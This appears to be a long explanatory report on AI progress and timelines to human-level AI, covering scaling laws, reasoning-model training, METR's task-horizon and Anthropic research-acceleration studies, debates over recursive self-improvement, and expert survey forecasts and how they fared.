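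Ilya Sutskever was one of the strongest believers in scaling when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. In December 2024 he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet". A year later he said that models generalise much worse than people do. He gave the example of a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. He compared such a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has less feel for the work than a student who practised for 100. He now runs a company that looks for better ways for models to learn, so he has a stake in this view, though he gave up a senior post at OpenAI before founding it.

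### Reasoning learned by trial and error

The new method behind o3 grew out of another unplanned discovery. In 2022 researchers found that language models solved more problems when told to think step by step. Adding that instruction raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%. It helped because the model could work out intermediate results before answering, as a person does on paper.

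Developers then made the trick part of training. The model attempts a problem with a known answer many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full account in January 2025. Its model's score on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 16% to more than 70% during this training. The model also began to write longer solutions and recheck its work without being shown how.

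Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress before and after reasoning models appeared. On three of four measures, reasoning models made an initial jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

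Both sides can claim this result. Sutskever and Chollet said that something new was needed, and it arrived. Supporters of scaling can answer that laboratories found it within a few years and then improved it by using more compute. The result does count against the stronger belief that language models had reached a dead end. Sutskever's prediction about pretraining has also done badly so far. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's published losses as evidence that pretraining is still improving.

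### Measuring the length of a task

METR's time horizon tracks ability directly instead of loss. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

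chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

The horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long the model works. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average over tasks of similar length on which the model performs very differently. The people METR timed were also new to each task, and an employee who knew the project would probably have been faster.

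METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates using more tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, calculates that the horizon had been doubling about every three and a half months in recent models, or growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original seven-month pace. By May 2026 the best models were beyond the test's range, and METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

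Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) presented an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

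Office work shows a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. Epoch is one small employer with its own standards, but the finding bears more directly on human-level AI than another coding score would.

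### AI research as the program

The leading laboratories now plan to have AI do AI research. If a machine can do that work, it can look for whatever other abilities are missing, so the planners don't need a complete list of them. I. J. Good's 1962 plan ended with the same step, but he wanted to build a machine with an infant's mind first.

Chen reports that Sam Altman called this goal the "core thrust of our research program" when he gave OpenAI's target dates of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a full AI researcher. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on time that it had met the first target, by its own definition, and that Altman repeated this at the company's developer conference on 29 September. Unlike the intern, a full researcher would have to decide which tasks are worth doing, and METR's November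 results suggest that models are weakest at this.

AI can speed up research without leading much of it. If AI led a quarter of a laboratory's projects and people led as many as before, the laboratory would complete only a third more projects. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with the projects that people led.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested that kind of help by randomly assigning people to one of two Claude models from Anthropic and giving them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with one task, and no group worked without AI.

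METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the whole company. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks there, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Scores on a capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess.

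Another plausible explanation is that the training method behind reasoning models may have reached Anthropic late. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount a year later. When METR included every developer's models, the speed-up was only 1.4 times, which fits this explanation, though METR had other explanations for the difference.

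### The bend in the curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's loss figures gave a second sign of acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to OpenAI's 0.68–0.70 would take about three years at the old pace and five or six months at the new one.

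Under the scaling law alone, the loss falls by less each year if compute grows at a constant rate. If compute quadruples every year and b is 0.15, the avoidable error falls by 19% a year. An avoidable error of 0.25 would shrink by 0.047 in the first year but only by 0.020 in the fifth. For the loss to fall faster each year, developers must increase compute more steeply or find better methods.

Two possible explanations of the bend don't require AI to have made the discoveries. The first is a delayed catch-up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. On this account, when OpenAI fixed the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect together, and the pace should drop again. The second is that the measurement may have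 exaggerated the bend. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, that OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces partway through, and that the company admits its test data is small.

Models released over the next few months should help decide between these explanations, because a catch-up ends when the backlog is used up. Pachocki expects more progress, and wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Pretraining is a good subject for an AI that does research, because a computer can score every attempt by its loss.

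### Feedback and what could limit it

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next one is. Suppose each step makes researchers 1.5 times as productive, but the next step takes 1.2 times as much work. If the first step takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.2/1.5, or 9.6 months, the third takes 7.7, and progress keeps accelerating. If each step instead makes researchers 1.2 times as productive and the next takes 1.5 times as much work, the second step takes 15 months and the third about 19, so progress slows even though AI keeps improving.

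In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's finding at Anthropic to calculate how much faster methods must be improving. Ajeya Cotra, who made the "biological anchors" forecast in 2020, now works at METR but did not work on that study. Capabilities depend on both computing power and the efficiency of the methods. If better methods normally supply half of the growth in capabilities, they must improve three times as fast to double that growth, because computing power is still growing at its old rate. If they supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

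Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a standard economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty in the speed-up and for ideas becoming harder to find, and estimates that it would take about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra notes that simple extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year.

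The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools are much better now, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging how much they help.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's report shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed, and rules out the view that a fixed supply of computers would stop extra labour from helping at all. Computing power could still become the limit later. He considers it an open question whether progress will run away, but expects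 fully automated research to make progress two or three times faster even if it does not.

Experiments also take time. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. If a project needs three months of thinking and programming and three months of training, doing the first part ten times faster cuts the total from six months to 3.3, a speedup of only 1.8 times. The scaling law can reduce this delay, because researchers can try an idea on small models and extend the curve, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. But some ideas show most of their benefit only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses an invented example in which a design saves about 10% of the compute in a small run but three-quarters in a run 100,000 times larger. A researcher who can only do small runs might discard it. Davidson guesses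 that this is a minor obstacle, because companies probably measure their progress every few months at close to full scale.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. This is evidence about Anthropic's work in 2026, most of which had clear measures of success, but it is weaker evidence about the parts that remain. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

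The companies could also decide to slow down. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to propose that laboratories agree on limits on loss, passing each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, a physicist who helped discover the scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He warned that the loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much this later learning contributes. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best ones did overall. If the same holds for the leading laboratories, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

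## What experts have forecast and why they disagree

Forecasts for human-level AI now range from next year to the second half of the century. People who work on AI hold views at both ends of that range, and some of the widest gaps are between answers to almost the same question, worded differently within a single survey.

### Surveys from 2006 to 2024

The 2006 poll on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence took place at AI@50, a conference Dartmouth College held for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer workshop. Of the 123 respondents, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose more than 50 years, so the median answer was more than 50 years. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is a much more demanding standard than human-level AI, because a machine could do every desk job without simulating grief, for example.

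In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about a less demanding milestone: when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They wrote to 549 people, including conference participants, members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors in the field, and 170 replied. People who took the subject seriously were probably more likely to answer. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, almost the same as the AGI-09 attendees had given for the Turing test. Among the 29 respondents from the most-cited group, the median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

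The research project AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, inviting only researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each round. Respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes plumbing and surgery, so the milestone is far stricter than human-level AI. The table gives the dates by which respondents thought it had an even chance of being reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) recalculated these dates by a single method.

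| Survey | Respondents | What machines must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years away |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | The same | 2060 |
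| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047 |

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. By then one of their forecasts, about mathematics, had failed.

The forecast date for human-level AI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, respondents who worked out the date for human-level AI from their forecasts for individual tasks would not have changed it so much, so many of them were probably giving a general impression.

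To get the AI Impacts dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve through three points from each respondent, such as a 10% chance in five years. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%, so the dates are not ordinary medians. If three people give the chance of success by 2047 as 20%, 30% and 100%, the average is 50%, although two of the three think success by then is unlikely. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging depend on the analyst's judgment.

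Small changes of wording matter even more. Half of the 2023 respondents named the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach a given level, and the other half gave the chance for a given year. An even chance was 17 years away according to the first group's answers and 34 years away according to the second group's. Grace and colleagues didn't know which was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

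These surveys fall between a plan-based and a trend-based forecast. For the narrower tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the job within a year if it tried, so respondents were estimating when laboratories would be able to do these tasks, whether or not they chose to. AI Impacts also asked how halving each of five inputs would have affected AI progress over the previous decade. Respondents thought halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and halving researchers' effort or the progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. This gives only mild support to people who forecast from computing trends, because respondents thought all five inputs mattered a good deal, and so many of them answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misread the question.

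### 2047 for every task, 2116 for every job

In the same 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked another group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their answers gave an even chance by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every *task*. This gap makes little sense if both groups understood the questions as written. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do the surgeon's job. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

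Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible causes. One is that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain the gap only if respondents thought a catastrophe was quite likely.

The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Respondents first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and only then gave a date for all labour. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job will probably give a later date than someone who has thought about "tasks" in general. The category of hard jobs they named most often, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work, where AI has since advanced fastest.

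Respondents may also have read the questions differently. They may have thought of screen work when asked about "tasks" and of physical work, such as lifting patients and repairing roofs, when asked about "occupations". Some may have estimated when employers would replace all workers, although the question asked only when they could. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which took decades to spread because people and organisations had to change how they worked. A respondent who shared that view and was thinking about adoption could reasonably have given a date in the next century.

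Neither 2047 nor 2116 deserves much weight as a date, but the gap between them shows that rewording the question can move the answer five times as far as the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 did.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its participants are experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists, as well as members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round, from April and May 2026. That round defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more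 than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. News reports tend to repeat the 2050 without its condition. Panellists first gave the chance of AGI before 2100, with a median of 80%, and then a date on the assumption that it would come by then. Multiplying the two gives the overall chance:

- by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 80% × 75% = 60%

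An unconditional even chance therefore falls in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because it combines medians from two separate questions.

The institute also asked when most panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, not when it would exist. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, followed by a decade of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2045. *Introducing LEAP* says the same wording caused trouble in an earlier round, and the institute corrected its report after a reader's criticism. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will describe 2030 as a time of rapid AI progress, which is not the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

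The AI Futures Project expects much earlier dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the group's detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its members' median forecasts were later. In spring 2026, it reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

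The group changed its forecasts again in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of them expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that before 2028 an AI will surpass the top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of the superhuman researcher before 2029.

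They started from METR's figures. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace by 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7, to 1.7 times its old level. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup from AI by November at under 4%. They then extrapolated from several measures. The recent pace of progress and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated both gave dates in the second half of 2027, while the staff's estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

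The methods agree fairly well, but they mostly draw on data from one company over about a year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic was simply late in adopting the training method behind reasoning models, as nostalgebraist suggested, all the estimates would be too early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group moved in the right direction, but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also warns against expecting superintelligence that year.

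On 27 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel had planned a debate but found that they agreed on a great deal (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They differed most over the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil said 10–20%, though Patel gives his figure as about 20%.

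| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Beats nine out of ten professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Above 50% before 2029 |
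| Erdil | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The gap between Kokotajlo's 50% and Erdil's 20% is smaller than it sounds. A 50% chance means even odds, and 20% means odds of one to four. Erdil would therefore move to 50% on seeing evidence that is four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't. A year of data on AI-driven research could well provide that evidence, or equally strong evidence against an explosion, which would move Kokotajlo to 20%.

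### How recent forecasts turned out

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. He found that company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, and that they had been only slightly so. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have made good forecasts.

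| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by length | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

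Todd's forecasts in the table were well above the average, so most people's were further off than his. He and the majority correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Todd chose the measures himself, and they favour things that are easy to count, such as test scores and revenue. The four misses in the table also share a cause, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. AI progress sped up in 2024, and anyone who expected it to slow again was wrong about nearly everything.

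In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). In July it raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. The scenario's final year, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

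The individual results behind this average vary widely. Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted that the best score on a set of real programming problems would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, however, reached $20 billion, above the $18 billion they had predicted. They graded their own forecasts, and in February they chose to report the lower figure of 65%, averaged over categories, rather than 75%, averaged over individual predictions. They had written the scenario around their most likely year rather than their median, so they expected events to run somewhat slower than the story.

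Events since 2024 have thus fallen between the two groups, faster than most experts expected and slower than *AI 2027*.

### A famous problem in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize problems. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem of this kind. According to Todd, the median forecast in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 the most confident quarter of the LEAP panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter put it at 30% or less.

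In September 2026, 21 months after the survey with the 2054 median, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure, friction and outside forces. Friction within the fluid smooths out the motion, but the flow can also concentrate into ever smaller and faster swirls. Mathematicians had not known whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. The system proved that it need not, because the equations can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force, so the proof counts as a solution.

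Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that a computer has checked it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved, with much help from AI, that the speeds can become infinite even without an outside force. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the idea for the September proof. That would affect how original we judge the system to be, but it does little to defend the forecast of 2054, because by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

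Few people predicted this. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

A median of 2054 does not mean that respondents ruled out 2026, and unlikely things sometimes happen even when forecasters give honest odds. But the respondents also got the order wrong. In 2023 they expected a machine to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, ten years before one could solve a problem like Navier–Stokes. The proof came first, and robots still can't do the wiring. Researchers seem to have judged how hard tasks are for machines by how hard they are for people, a mistake Moravec warned against in 1988. Todd admits he made a related mistake in thinking there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, which models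 were already solving, and problems that need a new insight.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Forecasters disagree partly because they define their milestones differently. An AI that can do AI research need not be able to do every white-collar job, let alone physical work such as wiring a house. Erdil can therefore expect full automation in 2040 and still allow a one in five chance of superhuman AI before 2029. Some forecasters do not define their milestone at all. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* by predicting "AGI 2027" without defining it, although he grades his predictions every year. Of the ten he made the year before, two came true, five partly did and three failed. No future event can settle a disagreement over definitions, so the record since 2024 has not tested this one.

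Different choices about how far to extend a trend explain a good deal more of the disagreement. When the eighth LEAP survey opened in April 2026, the best model could complete 80% of software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The median expert expected this time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling every seven months, the pace METR had measured in 2025 before it found that progress had sped up. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model with a horizon of just over three hours. The same experts did not expect a horizon of eight hours until about 2030, though the seven-month pace would have reached it by autumn 2027. They had extended that pace for a few months and then assumed that progress would slow further.

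Todd made two mistakes in his forecasts. He was unsure whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of test scores as rising by equal amounts when, at low levels, they tend to multiply. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and four doublings from 2% lead to 32%, while adding two points four times leads only to 10%. So far, forecasters who extended the recent trend have done better than those who expected a return to the old one. But this can change without warning. The travel speeds Toffler wrote about stopped rising soon afterward.

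Many researchers, including most of the academics in the AAAI survey, also suspect that an essential idea is missing. Models can't lack a general ability to produce new ideas, because machines have solved famous open problems in mathematics, the kind of work that Armstrong and Sotala used as their example of insight. The view that models lack the ability to keep learning on the job is still untested. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because models lack basic learning abilities. Yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. The two views are consistent if AI researchers, human or artificial, work out how to give models those abilities within a few years.

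That possibility makes AI's effect on research the main dispute in late 2026. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as slow learning from few examples to "melt away" once AI does all the research. Erdil doubts that better software alone can sustain the feedback loop with a fixed stock of computers and data. He thinks the evidence is too thin to expect improvement to continue through many factors of ten. The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?* describes a closed workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, where specialists could not agree on what automated AI research would do. METR's findings at Anthropic are the first substantial test, and they support those who expected a large effect early. But the findings cover a roughly twofold speed-up, and the dispute is over whether it will grow to tenfold or more.

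Sceptics most often explain the disagreement by pointing to incentives. AI companies raise money on the promise of fast progress, and by early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Their employees are optimistic too. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's employees, but only 39% of American adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the employees think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

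Employees know about unreleased models and also gain if the company succeeds, and a survey cannot separate the two influences. The record since 2024 shows that self-interest has not made the leaders' short-range forecasts much worse than other people's. Superforecasters, who had no financial stake in the companies, did worse. But Todd's correction, which stretches six months to up to 18, would stretch a five-year forecast to between five and fifteen years. The leaders' 2025 predictions would then put AGI between 2030 and 2040, and none of the dates they predicted has arrived yet.
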